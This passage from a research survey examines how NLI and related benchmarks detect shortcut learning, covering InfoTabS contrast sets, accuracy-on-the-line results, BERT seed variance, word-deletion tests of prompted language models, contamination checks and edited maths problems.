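| Person's name replaced | 32.7 | 24.7 | 19.0 |

The models rank in the same order on paraphrases and changed numbers as on α1, but the order reverses on changed names. Some of the reversal may come from the labels. Shankarampeta and colleagues label every hypothesis with a new name as neutral, but if a table lists an album's producers, a reader could reasonably judge a hypothesis that names a different producer to be false. A model that answers "contradiction" more often in such cases would score lower without necessarily reasoning worse.

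### Accuracy on the line

Researchers in image recognition have compared held-out accuracy with accuracy on new kinds of data for far more models. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from simple classifiers to large neural networks, and plotted each model's held-out accuracy against its accuracy on data from a different source. For many pairs of datasets, the points fell almost exactly on a line.

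The line is straight only after a change of scale called the probit transform, written Φ⁻¹. It converts an accuracy into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. A gain from 97% to 98% therefore counts for more than a gain from 50% to 51%. On this scale,

Φ⁻¹(accuracy on new data) ≈ *a* × Φ⁻¹(held-out accuracy) + *b*

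where *a* and *b* depend on the two datasets. The fit is measured by *R*², the share of the variation in the new scores that the line accounts for. It was 0.997 for 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and tested on a remake of its test set. For 162 models trained on satellite images from 2002 to 2013 and tested on images from 2016 to 2018, it was 0.984.

Most models lost accuracy on the new data, but the size of the loss was predictable from held-out accuracy because the two accuracies had a linear relationship. Changing a network's design, training time or amount of training data changed both accuracies but not the relationship between them. Where such a relationship holds, the model with the highest held-out accuracy is also the most accurate on the new data.

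The four InfoTabS models also fit lines of this kind, with *R*² of 0.99 for α2 and 0.98 for α3, although four points that all rise together will often fit a line well. The lines are still useful for judging the system of Neeraja and colleagues, which had a held-out accuracy of 78.4%. At that accuracy, they predict about 70.5% on α2 and 71.4% on α3, and the system scored 72.0% and 70.0%. Its large gains on the harder sets are therefore roughly what its smaller gain on α1 would predict.

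Miller and colleagues recommend this comparison for any method meant to make models more robust. The method should put a model above the line, since better held-out accuracy alone would move it along the line. However, mixing a model's answers with random guesses can also lift it above a probit line, while lowering its accuracy on both sets.

People score 84.0% on α1 and 83.9% on α2, which puts them well above the α2 line. A model on that line with the same α1 accuracy would score about 78% on α2.

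Accuracy on changed data does not always rise linearly with held-out accuracy. When Miller and colleagues added random noise to the CIFAR-10 photographs, the *R*² of the linear fit fell to 0.44. They also trained models to find tumours in tissue samples and tested them on samples from another hospital. Models with 95% held-out accuracy scored between about 50%, which is chance, and 95% on the new samples.

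### A hundred copies of BERT

The best-known example of such a spread in NLI comes from *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, in which McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times. Each run started from the same pre-trained weights, and the random seed changed only the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT.

The copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MultiNLI's development set. They also made many of the same errors: any two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average, and 526 of the 9,815 examples defeated all 100 copies. Yet these are the copies whose accuracy ranged from 5% to 55% on the non-entailed word-overlap examples in HANS. The range was wider still for some sentence types, as these accuracies (in per cent) show:

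| Premise | Hypothesis it does not entail | Lowest | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge behind the manager saw the doctors | The doctors saw the manager | 4 | 76 | 41 |
| The senators mentioned the artist | The artist mentioned the senators | 0 | 66 | 19 |
| The senators were helped by the managers | The senators helped the managers | 0 | 4 | 1 |

All the copies failed on passives, so the seed made little difference there. It mattered most where only some copies had learned to use word order.

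Later work suggests that these copies had learned different solutions. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that Juneja and colleagues found the 100 copies in different "basins", regions of possible weights within which a model can change gradually without its errors rising much. The copies that did relatively well on the word-overlap sentences lay in one basin, and those that treated a sentence as little more than a bag of words lay in another.

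Choosing the copy with the best held-out score would probably not solve the problem. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned BERT-base 1,000 times on a small dataset of possible paraphrases. The top 15% of copies on the validation data were on average only 0.09 points better than the others on the test data. The copies' test scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the estimated standard deviation of their true accuracy was only 0.21 points, so most of the differences in test scores were due to luck with a particular set of examples. For BERT-large, the estimated true standard deviation was 2.08 points, and held-out scores did identify some of the better copies.

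### How both results can be true

Held-out accuracy depends much more on how a model handles common kinds of example than on how it handles rare ones. McCoy and colleagues found only 261 pairs that contradict the word-overlap rule among the roughly 400,000 in MultiNLI's training data. At that rate, a development set of 9,815 pairs would contain about six. If one model's accuracy on such pairs were 50 points higher than another's, it would get about three more of them right, which would add 0.03 points to its overall accuracy. On the 5,000 word-overlap examples in HANS whose correct answer is non-entailment, the same difference would change the score by 50 points.

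The remade photograph collections have roughly the same mix of easy and hard cases as the originals, so a model that improves on an original usually improves on its remake.

Miller and colleagues give a mathematical version of this contrast. In their simplified setting, two classes of example form round clouds of points in a space with *d* dimensions, and a model separates them with a flat boundary. The new data come from shifting the clouds in a random direction and changing their width. The probit-transformed accuracies on the original and new data then lie close to a line, and the possible deviation from it shrinks in proportion to 1/√*d*. The proof requires the direction of the shift to be independent of the model. If somebody uses knowledge of the model to choose the direction, the accuracies may no longer lie close to a line.

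HANS is closer to the second case. Its designers chose sentences on which a suspected shortcut fails, though they didn't tailor them to particular copies of BERT. A copy that uses the shortcut gets nearly all of these sentences wrong, while other copies can do much better.

Repetition within a test set adds to the spread in accuracy between models. The 5,000 examples come from five sentence templates, so a model that mishandles one template may get up to 1,000 examples wrong. Miller and colleagues tested the effect of repetition by building test sets from many altered versions of a few photographs. Accuracy on the new data then varied much more between models.

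α2 has more varied sentences, since its edits follow whatever the crowd workers happened to write, and a third of its hypotheses are unedited. Its scores also seem more stable. Neeraja and colleagues report standard deviations of 0.33 to 0.86 points across three training runs of their models, over all the InfoTabS sets. Three runs could easily miss an unusual copy, but a spread like the one on HANS, where the standard deviation was 12 points, would probably have shown up.

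Accuracy on new data can also fall as held-out accuracy rises. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong training labels, combined with features irrelevant to the task, can cause this. Shortcut features can contribute. NLI datasets contain both shortcuts and disputed labels, so the same could happen there in principle, though it does not happen with the InfoTabS models.

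### Seven other NLI test sets

If accuracy on one unfamiliar test set is a good measure of generalisation, models that do well on it should also do well on others. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, tested this with two families of language models, OPT and OLMo2, with 2.7 to 32 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on up to 128 examples from SNLI or MultiNLI and tested it on the other dataset and six more. They left out neutral examples, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

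Here are some of the accuracies (in per cent) after training on 128 SNLI examples. SciTail uses questions from science exams, and PAWS consists of sentence pairs that share most of their words but may differ in meaning.

| | SNLI (held-out) | MultiNLI | SciTail | HANS | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 2.7 billion | 94.2 | 78.6 | 74.1 | 51.4 | 50.6 |
| OPT, 30 billion | 96.1 | 86.0 | 76.8 | 58.8 | 49.7 |
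| OLMo2, 7 billion | 90.6 | 70.7 | 56.9 | 61.8 | 64.6 |
| OLMo2, 32 billion | 98.0 | 84.1 | 60.7 | 66.7 | 69.6 |

Within each family, the larger model has higher held-out accuracy and does better on every other set, except that both OPT models are at chance on PAWS. Between families, a model with higher held-out accuracy does not always do better on the other sets. The smaller OLMo2 model has the lowest held-out accuracy of the four and does worse than both OPT models on MultiNLI and SciTail, but it does better than both on HANS and PAWS.

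Comparisons like these mix up a model's general quality with its ability to generalise. Boglioni and colleagues therefore also followed each model through training. At several points *t* they measured its held-out accuracy, predicted its accuracy on each other test set *d* from that figure, and took the difference:

*e*(*d*, *t*) = accuracy on *d* at *t* − accuracy predicted from held-out accuracy at *t*

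A positive *e* means the model does better on *d* than expected from its held-out accuracy. They then correlated the values of *e* between pairs of test sets. If generalisation were a single ability, the correlations should mostly be positive. Some were strongly positive and others negative, and the same pair could correlate positively in one model and negatively in another. Neither larger models nor a different training set produced a clear pattern.

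The training sets were small and the models fairly old, and the researchers could not rule out that some of the test data was in the models' pre-training data. None of the test sets was a contrast set as Gardner and colleagues define the term. But the result weakens any general claim about generalisation that relies on a single test set, such as HANS.

### Do unfamiliar test sets detect known shortcuts?

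In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) examined more directly whether unfamiliar data reveal shortcuts. They studied question-answering models, which find the answer to a question in a passage. All the models had trained on SQuAD, a dataset about Wikipedia articles. Some were among the most downloaded models of this kind, and the researchers trained the others.

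They ranked the models by accuracy on each of five other question-answering datasets, and separately by reliance on five known shortcuts, such as choosing an answer close to words from the question. To measure reliance on a shortcut, they split SQuAD's held-out questions into those the shortcut could solve and those it could not, then calculated how much each model's accuracy dropped from the first group to the second.

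They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

It is 1 if two rankings agree completely, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. The agreement with the average ranking for shortcut reliance was:

| Accuracy on | τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 91% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 88% |
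| NewsQA | 0.75 | 88% |
| SQuAD (held-out) | 0.70 | 85% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 63% |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 55% |

(A second table in the paper gives 0.87 for TriviaQA and 0.78 for AdversarialQA.) Accuracy on three of the unfamiliar datasets was slightly better than held-out accuracy for identifying the models that avoid shortcuts, and accuracy on two was much worse. NaturalQuestions was barely better than chance. Even a good overall τ did not guarantee that the top-scoring model was the one that relied least on shortcuts. The top model on NewsQA could rely on shortcuts 23% more than the best model did.

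Held-out accuracy may predict shortcut use less well than these results suggest. The shortcut measure uses the same SQuAD questions, and a model that gets nearly all of them right has little room for a large drop in accuracy between the two groups. Some of the agreement between the rankings therefore comes from using the same questions.

Testing on an unfamiliar dataset can fail to reveal a model's reliance on a shortcut if the shortcut works there too. Štefánik and colleagues checked this by training RoBERTa-large on each dataset and measuring its reliance on the SQuAD shortcuts. The average drop was 3.2% after training on SQuAD, about the same after NaturalQuestions, and more than 15% after TriviaQA or SearchQA. The datasets evidently share many shortcuts, much as MultiNLI's unseen genres contain the same writers' cues as its training genres.

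Sharing doesn't explain which datasets make good tests, since TriviaQA encouraged shortcuts more strongly than any dataset except SearchQA, yet was the best at detecting them. The researchers suspect that the format of the datasets explains the difference. SearchQA's passages contain markers between sections and those in NaturalQuestions contain references, so a model's score may depend largely on how well it handles these features. Long tables could have a similar effect on α3.

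### Bowman and Dahl's objection

By 2021, models matched or beat crowd workers on many standard language tests but still failed simple examples. One response was to replace those tests with harder ones. In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) argue that this guarantees low scores without fixing the flaws in the old tests. They say a benchmark needs to cover the abilities it is meant to test, have reliable labels, contain enough examples to detect real differences, and discourage socially biased models, and that difficulty alone ensures none of these.

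They mainly criticise adversarial filtering, in which researchers keep only the examples that an existing model gets wrong. Suppose the existing model fails on 200 of 1,000 candidate examples, and those 200 become the test. A new model that fails on only 100 of the original 1,000, all of them among the 200, scores 50%. Another new model that fails on 200 different examples scores 100%, even though it makes twice as many errors. A model can therefore score higher by making different errors from the old model, as well as by making fewer. The test may also leave out whole areas of language that the old model handled.

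Contrast sets and α2 avoid this problem because no model helps to select the examples. Bowman and Dahl list contrast sets among the promising ways to improve crowdsourced tests. They are more doubtful about general benchmarks that experts write from scratch, since experts tend to concentrate on phenomena that researchers already study. They accept expert-written tests for diagnosing particular failures, which is how McCoy and colleagues used HANS.

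They would prefer a better test of the ordinary kind, with training and test examples from the same source. The hundred copies of BERT are the best evidence against this proposal. Cleaner labels would not have helped to tell the copies apart. Nor would any realistic increase in the size of the test set, because detecting a difference of 0.03 points would take several million test pairs.

Bowman and Dahl want a benchmark to reflect the full range of language in its domain, so they could answer that a valid test would contain more of the missing cases. But somebody still has to identify and write those cases, as the makers of HANS and contrast sets did. The remaining disagreement is whether to mix them into the main test or score them separately. Gupta and colleagues favour separate test sets with controlled differences, and the BERT results support them, since a handful of unusual pairs barely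 changes an overall average.

The objection is stronger when researchers use one difficult set to rank models in general. The smaller OLMo2 model scores 15 points higher than the larger OPT model on PAWS but 20 points lower on SciTail.

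## Do current large language models still use these shortcuts?

Most of the failures described so far come from models fine-tuned on examples from the same dataset used to test them. People seldom fine-tune large language models for tasks like NLI, and instead prompt them with an explanation of the task and perhaps a few worked examples. When researchers damage the sentences, prompted models still fall back on cues left by the dataset's writers. There is much less evidence that the stronger models need those cues when the sentences are intact, but few published tests give recent models sentences edited to change the correct label.

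### What prompting changes

Fine-tuning on MultiNLI exposes a model to roughly 400,000 labelled pairs, and it can learn any cue that helps predict the labels. A prompt with eight examples offers far less opportunity to learn such cues. This affects what α2 can measure, because its edits reverse the labels that the InfoTabS writers' habits would predict. If a model never learned those habits, the edits should not lower its score. RoBERTa-large did no worse on α2 than on α1 when it had trained only on other NLI datasets.

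An unseen domain also means something different for a prompted model, which has not been fine-tuned on the training tables. α1's albums are as new to it as α3's diseases, though both subjects are familiar because web training data includes Wikipedia, where all the tables come from. If such a model did worse on α3 than on α1, the likely reasons would be α3's longer tables and more disputed labels. The model might also judge a claim about when chemists discovered fluorine from its training data, without finding the row in the table.

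Training on web text also risks contamination, where test examples appear in a model's training data. SNLI, MultiNLI and InfoTabS have been online with their labels for years. Contrast sets have the same problem once published, because a model can memorise an edited sentence and its new label as easily as an original. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) finds that contamination accounts for some of the apparent ability of language models to make predictions from unfamiliar tables.

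A high score from a prompted model could therefore come from inference, cues, memory of the test, or knowledge of the subject.

### Deleting the nouns

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tried to separate these explanations in November 2026 by deleting words that a reader would need. A program labels each word by class, such as noun, verb or adjective, then removes every word of one class from both the premise and the hypothesis. Removing the nouns might turn the caption "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock" into "A selling talking to two on a loading", and the hypothesis "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks" into "A is not taking for any of her". The "not" is still there, but a reader can no longer judge whether the hypothesis contradicts the premise.

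They tested eight language models. Four have downloadable weights: Qwen3.8-27B, Muse Glimmer 30B, and two sizes of OLMo 3, which dates from late 2025. They queried the other four, Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Grok 4.7 and GPT-4o, through a cloud service in November 2026. GPT-4o is much older, from 2024. The selection includes no models from Anthropic or Google, and none from OpenAI newer than GPT-4o. Grok 4.7 reasons before it answers, while the others had to answer directly. They used fine-tuned RoBERTa models as a comparison.

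The models start from different accuracies, so the researchers calculated how much of its lead over guessing each one keeps:

*R* = 100 × (*s*(damaged) − *c*) / (*s*(intact) − *c*)

Here *s* is accuracy and *c* is the accuracy expected from guessing, which is one third for three labels. *R* is 100% if accuracy doesn't drop and 0% if it drops to the level of guessing. RoBERTa-base scored 87.8% on intact MultiNLI pairs and 72.8% on pairs with the nouns removed. Its margin over guessing fell from 54.5 points to 39.5, so *R* is 72%.

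Damaged text also pushes language models towards a single answer. When nouns were removed, Muse Glimmer gave the same answer to 96% of the MultiNLI pairs, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so for 87%. A model might still score "contradiction" higher for some pairs than for others while always scoring "neutral" highest, and ordinary accuracy would not show that difference. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis therefore subtracted each answer's average score over all the pairs from its score on each pair, then picked the answer with the highest result. This adjustment, which doesn't use the correct labels, raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's *R* on MultiNLI from 22% to 49%.

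The table shows accuracy on intact pairs and *R* without nouns, both as percentages. The comparison dataset is Adversarial NLI (ANLI), whose writers tried to fool strong models and so had less reason to use obvious cues. The ANLI figures are averages over its three rounds.

| | MultiNLI, intact | MultiNLI, *R* | ANLI, intact | ANLI, *R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (fine-tuned) | 87.8 | 72 | 56.1 | 24 |
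| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3 | 70 | 61.6 | 19 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8 | 68 | 51.4 | 14 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9 | 63 | 75.2 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 56 | 71.4 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2 | 49 | 57.7 | 25 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2 | 47 | 55.6 | 25 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7 | 36 | 63.6 | 23 |
| Grok 4.7 (reasoning) | 71.8 | 43 | 77.9 | 38 |

The systems that answer directly keep 36–72% of their lead on MultiNLI but only 14–29% on ANLI. Mistral Large 3 is at the bottom of the MultiNLI range partly because its provider returns no answer scores, so its results could not be corrected for a bias towards one answer. Size made little difference, judging by the two OLMo models. Neither OLMo model did better with five noun-free examples in the prompt than with five intact ones.

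Grok 4.7 is the exception, with nearly the same *R* on both datasets. It is too early to credit this to reasoning. Grok's figures are also uncorrected and come from 400 items per task, so its MultiNLI figure has a margin of error of roughly 12 points either way.

The gap between the two datasets may exist because ANLI hypotheses depend more on specific content, so it doesn't by itself show that cues are responsible. When the researchers deleted only the numerals, Qwen3.8-27B kept 97% of its lead on MultiNLI and 68% on ANLI. A shortcut like associating "not" with contradiction can't explain that difference.

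### Looking for signs of memory

MultiNLI is old and widely copied, so a model might recognise its sentence pairs even with the nouns removed. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis checked for this in three ways.

They hid one word in each item and had Qwen3.8-27B guess it. On tasks with two sentences, it guessed 43–70% of the hidden words exactly, but many of those words also occurred in the other sentence, so this is not strong evidence of memorisation. When they hid only words that occurred nowhere else in the item, the rate fell to 23–35% and was about as high for ANLI as for MultiNLI.

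They also examined the probability that a model gives to the least predictable words of each item, which should be higher if the model has seen the text in training. For OLMo 3 32B, these probabilities were highest on the first two rounds of ANLI. Those rounds take their premises from Wikipedia, so the model was probably trained on the articles, but not necessarily on the test itself.

The most direct check used OLMo's public pre-training text. The researchers searched it for runs of 13 consecutive words from the test items. They found 72% of the premises in ANLI's first round and 71% in its second, but only 21% of MultiNLI's. They found only 1–4% of long hypotheses. If having read the premises made models robust to missing nouns, models should have been more robust on ANLI than on MultiNLI, but they were less robust.

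They then compared items whose premises they had found with the remaining items, for four models, four test sets and five kinds of damage. Seven of the 80 comparisons gave a difference larger than chance would normally produce. Four would be expected by chance alone, and the seven did not all point in the same direction. The losses for items with familiar premises and for the others differed by 0.8 points on average, too little to matter.

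These checks can't rule out memorisation. The search covered the text used for OLMo 2, the previous version, and it would miss a reworded copy of the test. Nobody outside the companies can search the training data of the other models.

### Signs of cues

When given only the hypothesis, OLMo 3 32B kept 39% of its lead over guessing on MultiNLI. Its accuracy was about 55%, the same as that of the hypothesis-only classifier that Poliak and colleagues trained on the dataset in 2018. GPT-4o kept 26% of its lead, with an accuracy of about 46%. Prompted models can therefore predict many of the labels from the hypothesis alone. Their training data may have included NLI examples, but some cues can be used without training on the dataset. For example, a negated hypothesis naturally suggests the label "contradiction".

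Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested whether the same cues help when the nouns are missing. They trained a simple hypothesis-only classifier and divided MultiNLI into the items it got right ("easy") and those it got wrong ("hard"). When they deleted the nouns, the easy items lost less accuracy than the hard ones, by 7.5 points for OLMo 3 32B, 4.0 for OLMo 3 7B and 2.0 for Qwen3.8-27B. When they kept only nouns and verbs, which removes words like "not" and "no", the easy items lost 2.3–4.4 points more than the hard ones.

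The pattern did not hold for the other models. Without nouns, GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on easy items than on hard ones, the opposite of what would be expected if it relied on these cues. Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7 showed no reliable difference.

Results for single word classes give some further support. When the researchers kept adverbs along with nouns and verbs, the four downloadable models regained 19–24 percentage points of *R* on MultiNLI but only 1–5 on ANLI. Adverbs evidently matter much more to MultiNLI's labels. Some of this effect is legitimate, because the program that labels the words counts "not" and "never" as adverbs, and these change what a sentence means.

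### New items that no model had read

The strongest test uses 368 items written after the models had been trained. The premises come from Wikipedia articles and news summaries created after 1 September 2026. Two models outside the study, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.5, wrote hypotheses for these premises in two styles. For the first style, they followed the instructions given to MultiNLI's writers and saw examples from its training data. For the second, they were told to avoid the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. A smaller group of items pairs sentences from the first version of a new article with sentences from its current version.

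Fourteen volunteers labelled the items without seeing the intended answers. The researchers kept only items on which every label matched the intended one and nobody had reported a problem. This left 168 items in MultiNLI's style, 148 without cues and 52 from article revisions. As planned, a hypothesis-only classifier trained on MultiNLI scored higher on the MultiNLI-style items (65.5%) than on those without cues (41.9%), and a negation word appears in 39% of the MultiNLI-style contradictions but in none of those without cues.

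The models should lose their robustness on both kinds of new item if memory of MultiNLI explained the earlier results, but only on the items without cues if cues explained them. Each entry below gives *R* for items in MultiNLI's style and then for items without cues, except in the last column, which gives accuracy on intact items without cues. All figures are percentages.

| | Nouns deleted | Only nouns and verbs kept | Intact, no cues |
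|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72 / 47 | 49 / 71 | 97.3 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 75 / 57 | 50 / 62 | 98.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 73 / 54 | 59 / 74 | 94.6 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 54 / 45 | 50 / 68 | 98.0 |
| GPT-4o | 60 / 51 | 56 / 69 | 94.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53 / 49 | 46 / 70 | 96.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 52 / 37 | 42 / 68 | 93.2 |
| Grok 4.7 (reasoning) | 50 / 42 | not tested | 93.9 |

When nouns are removed, all eight models keep more of their lead on the items with cues than on the items without them. Among the items with cues, the models lose 11–28 points less on those that the hypothesis-only classifier labels correctly than on the rest, and the difference is statistically reliable for seven of the eight models. Grok 4.7 and the other cloud models show this effect here, though they did not show it on MultiNLI.

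The sets are small, and a rough calculation gives a margin of error of about 15 points on each model's gap between the two styles. Only the gaps for Qwen3.8-27B and the two OLMo models clearly exceed that. The eight results also aren't independent, since every model answered the same items. Most items were labelled by only one volunteer, none of the volunteers was a native English speaker, and the median time per item was 21 seconds. The hypotheses without cues are also longer, so the two styles differ in more than their cues.

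The reversal when only nouns and verbs remain is weaker evidence than it looks. Removing "not" from "The bridge did not open in September" makes the sentence claim the opposite, so even a model that used no shortcuts would be marked wrong against the original label. This can happen to about two in five of the contradictions in MultiNLI's style and to none of the contradictions without cues. Deleting nouns removes information but seldom reverses a sentence's meaning, so the first column of results is better evidence.

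### Using a cue and needing one

The eight models scored 93–98% on intact items without cues. They can evidently draw these inferences when the wording provides few clues to the answer, at least on clear items like those that passed the volunteers' check.

A model that has to label "A is not taking for any of her" has little to go on except the word "not". A person forced to answer would probably guess "contradiction" too. Such a guess shows that the model associates the cue with the label, but not that it relies on the cue when it can read the whole sentence. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude that robustness to missing words reveals more about the dataset than about the model.

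A further experiment suggests that language models can also answer without the evidence by using facts learned in training. BioASQ contains yes/no questions about biomedicine, with passages that support the answers. A classifier given only the questions did no better than always giving the most common answer, so the wording of the questions contains few usable cues. Five language models were then scored on how reliably they rated "yes" higher for questions whose answer is "yes" than for those whose answer is "no". Without the passages, they kept 64–89% of their lead over chance, most likely because their training had covered the biology. Prior knowledge may also have helped on ANLI, where many hypotheses concern facts from Wikipedia. Without the premise, GPT-4o kept 37% of its lead on ANLI, compared with 26% on MultiNLI.

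A test of whether a model depends on a cue must keep the sentence readable and make the cue point to the wrong answer, as HANS and label-changing edits do.

### HANS and edited InfoTabS hypotheses

On HANS, prompted models do far better than BERT did. Honda and Oka (2025), in *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning*, gave models eight labelled SNLI examples in the prompt and tested them on up to 500 items from each of several datasets, four times over. For Adversarial NLI the examples came from its own first round. The accuracies of two models from 2024, in per cent, were:

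| | SNLI | HANS | ANLI, round 1 | ANLI, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.0 | 88.1 | 70.7 | 61.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.8 | 86.9 | 74.0 | 64.1 |

Half of the HANS examples are entailments. Even if GPT-4o classified all of those correctly, it must also have classified about 76% of the others correctly, while BERT's accuracy on them was mostly below 10%. HANS has been public since 2019 and its sentences follow 30 templates, so the models could have seen many like them in training. The same models had some trouble with overlapping words on another task, recognising paraphrases. GPT-4o's accuracy was 83.7% on ordinary pairs of questions but 65.2% on PAWS, where the two sentences share most of their words.

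For InfoTabS, the most detailed results come from older models. Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Concurrent Robustness of Language Models Across Diverse Challenge Sets*, prompted three of them with original and edited hypotheses, using 300 pairs for each kind of edit. In their examples, typing errors and paraphrases keep the label, while a negation, a new number or a new place name changes it. The table gives the drop in accuracy from the originals to the edits, in points, when the prompt contained no worked examples:

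| | Typing errors | Paraphrase | Negation | Number | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 17.0 | 9.7 | 16.0 | 6.0 | 10.6 |
| Llama 2 70B | 5.0 | 5.7 | 12.0 | 15.0 | 10.0 |
| Flan-T5-XXL | 7.6 | 9.7 | 7.3 | 6.0 | 9.0 |

A model that ignores the table and follows the wording should lose the most points when an edit changes the label. Only Llama 2 shows that pattern. GPT-3.5 lost as much from typing errors as from negations, so its drop looks more like a general sensitivity to altered text. Flan-T5 lost about the same from every kind of edit, and it had been fine-tuned on NLI, so it is not a clear example of a prompted model. When the prompt included worked examples with reasoning, GPT-3.5's average drop fell from 11.9 points to 8.0.

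All three models date from 2022 or 2023. The α1, α2 and α3 scores that Gupta, Pandya and colleagues publish alongside these results are for fine-tuned RoBERTa-large. Newer models have also been tested on InfoTabS, but often with a single score for the whole dataset. *TABQAWORLD* (2026) gives 75.9% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 54.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and *From Table to Cell* (2026) also gives one InfoTabS figure per model. A single score can't show whether a model handles edited hypotheses worse than ordinary ones, which is why the dataset has three test sets.

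### Clinical trials

*SemEval-2024 Task 2* (Jullien, Valentino and Freitas, 2024) describes a competition in which systems read part of a breast cancer trial report and decided whether it entails or contradicts a statement, with no neutral label. The organisers made 5,000 edited statements from 500 test statements, using ChatGPT and then correcting its output by hand.

One original sentence, labelled as entailment, reads "The primary trial intervention protocol lasts a total of 14 days." Some edits keep that label by restating the duration as "2 weeks", rephrasing the sentence or adding a medical definition before it. Others change the label by making the protocol last "an entire year" or 3 hours.

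Two scores measure how a system responds. Let *f* be 1 if it answers "entailment" and 0 if it answers "contradiction", and let *y*ᵢ be an original statement and *x*ᵢ an edited version. Faithfulness covers the label-changing edits whose originals the system got right:

faithfulness = (1/*N*) × Σ |*f*(*y*ᵢ) − *f*(*x*ᵢ)|

It is the share of these edits on which the answer changes, as it should. Consistency covers the label-keeping edits:

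consistency = (1/*N*) × Σ (1 − |*f*(*y*ᵢ) − *f*(*x*ᵢ)|)

This is the share on which the answer stays the same, whether or not it is correct. It therefore differs from contrast consistency, and a system that always answered "entailment" would score a perfect 1. Contrast consistency on the label-changing pairs would equal faithfulness multiplied by accuracy on their originals.

Some of the results are below. F1 is the score on the unedited statements.

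| | F1 | Faithfulness | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, prompted | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Gemini Pro, prompted | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| SOLAR, prompted | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| SOLAR, fine-tuned | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large, fine-tuned | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| SciFive, fine-tuned | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.52 |

SciFive and Gemini Pro scored nearly the same on ordinary statements. When an edit reversed the label, Gemini Pro changed its correct answer nine times in ten and SciFive fewer than three times in ten. DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, almost matched GPT-4 on F1 but scored 28 points lower on faithfulness. Across the competition, systems that generate text averaged 15 points higher than classifiers such as DeBERTa on faithfulness, but only 2.5 points higher on F1. Fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the weak results, since the fine-tuned version of SOLAR, a language model with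 10.7 billion parameters, did better than the prompted version on all three measures.

GPT-4's main error was changing its answer when it shouldn't have, which it did on 22% of the edits that kept the label. A shortcut produces the opposite error, where the answer stays the same even though the label has changed. But the label-changing edits were probably easier. Replacing 14 days with a year is an obvious change, and every label-changing rephrasing has the label "contradiction". A system that tended to answer "contradiction" when it met an odd duration or a rewritten sentence would score higher on faithfulness and somewhat lower on consistency.

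These models all date from 2024 or earlier, including the prompted SOLAR system, although the paper describing it, *UniBuc at SemEval-2024 Task 2* (2026), appeared online more than two years after the competition. Researchers have since tested newer models on the unedited statements. In *Dissecting Clinical Reasoning in Language Models*, Jullien, Valentino and colleagues (2025) found an F1 of only 0.643 for GPT-4o-mini when the prompt gave no examples or reasoning instructions. Better prompts raised scores by up to 14 points. After allowing for the choice of model and for fine-tuning, the type of prompt accounted for 44% of the remaining variation in scores, so differences between prompted models may be partly due to their prompts.

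### Mathematics problems with a new answer

The same kind of edit works outside NLI. For *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) took 279 of the hardest problems from MATH, a collection based on American school competitions, and had 12 doctoral students write two edited versions of each. Both versions are equally close to the original in wording, and both change the answer. The original method still solves one version, but the other needs a new and harder method.

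They tested 18 models released up to early 2025. Here are the accuracies of six of them, in per cent:

| | Original | Edited, same method | Edited, new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |
| MetaMath 13B | 21.2 | 7.5 | 5.7 |

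The middle column is the closest to a contrast set, because the edits change the answer without adding difficulty. A model that had memorised answers would fail there. The two strongest models, which reason at length before answering, showed almost no drop in score.

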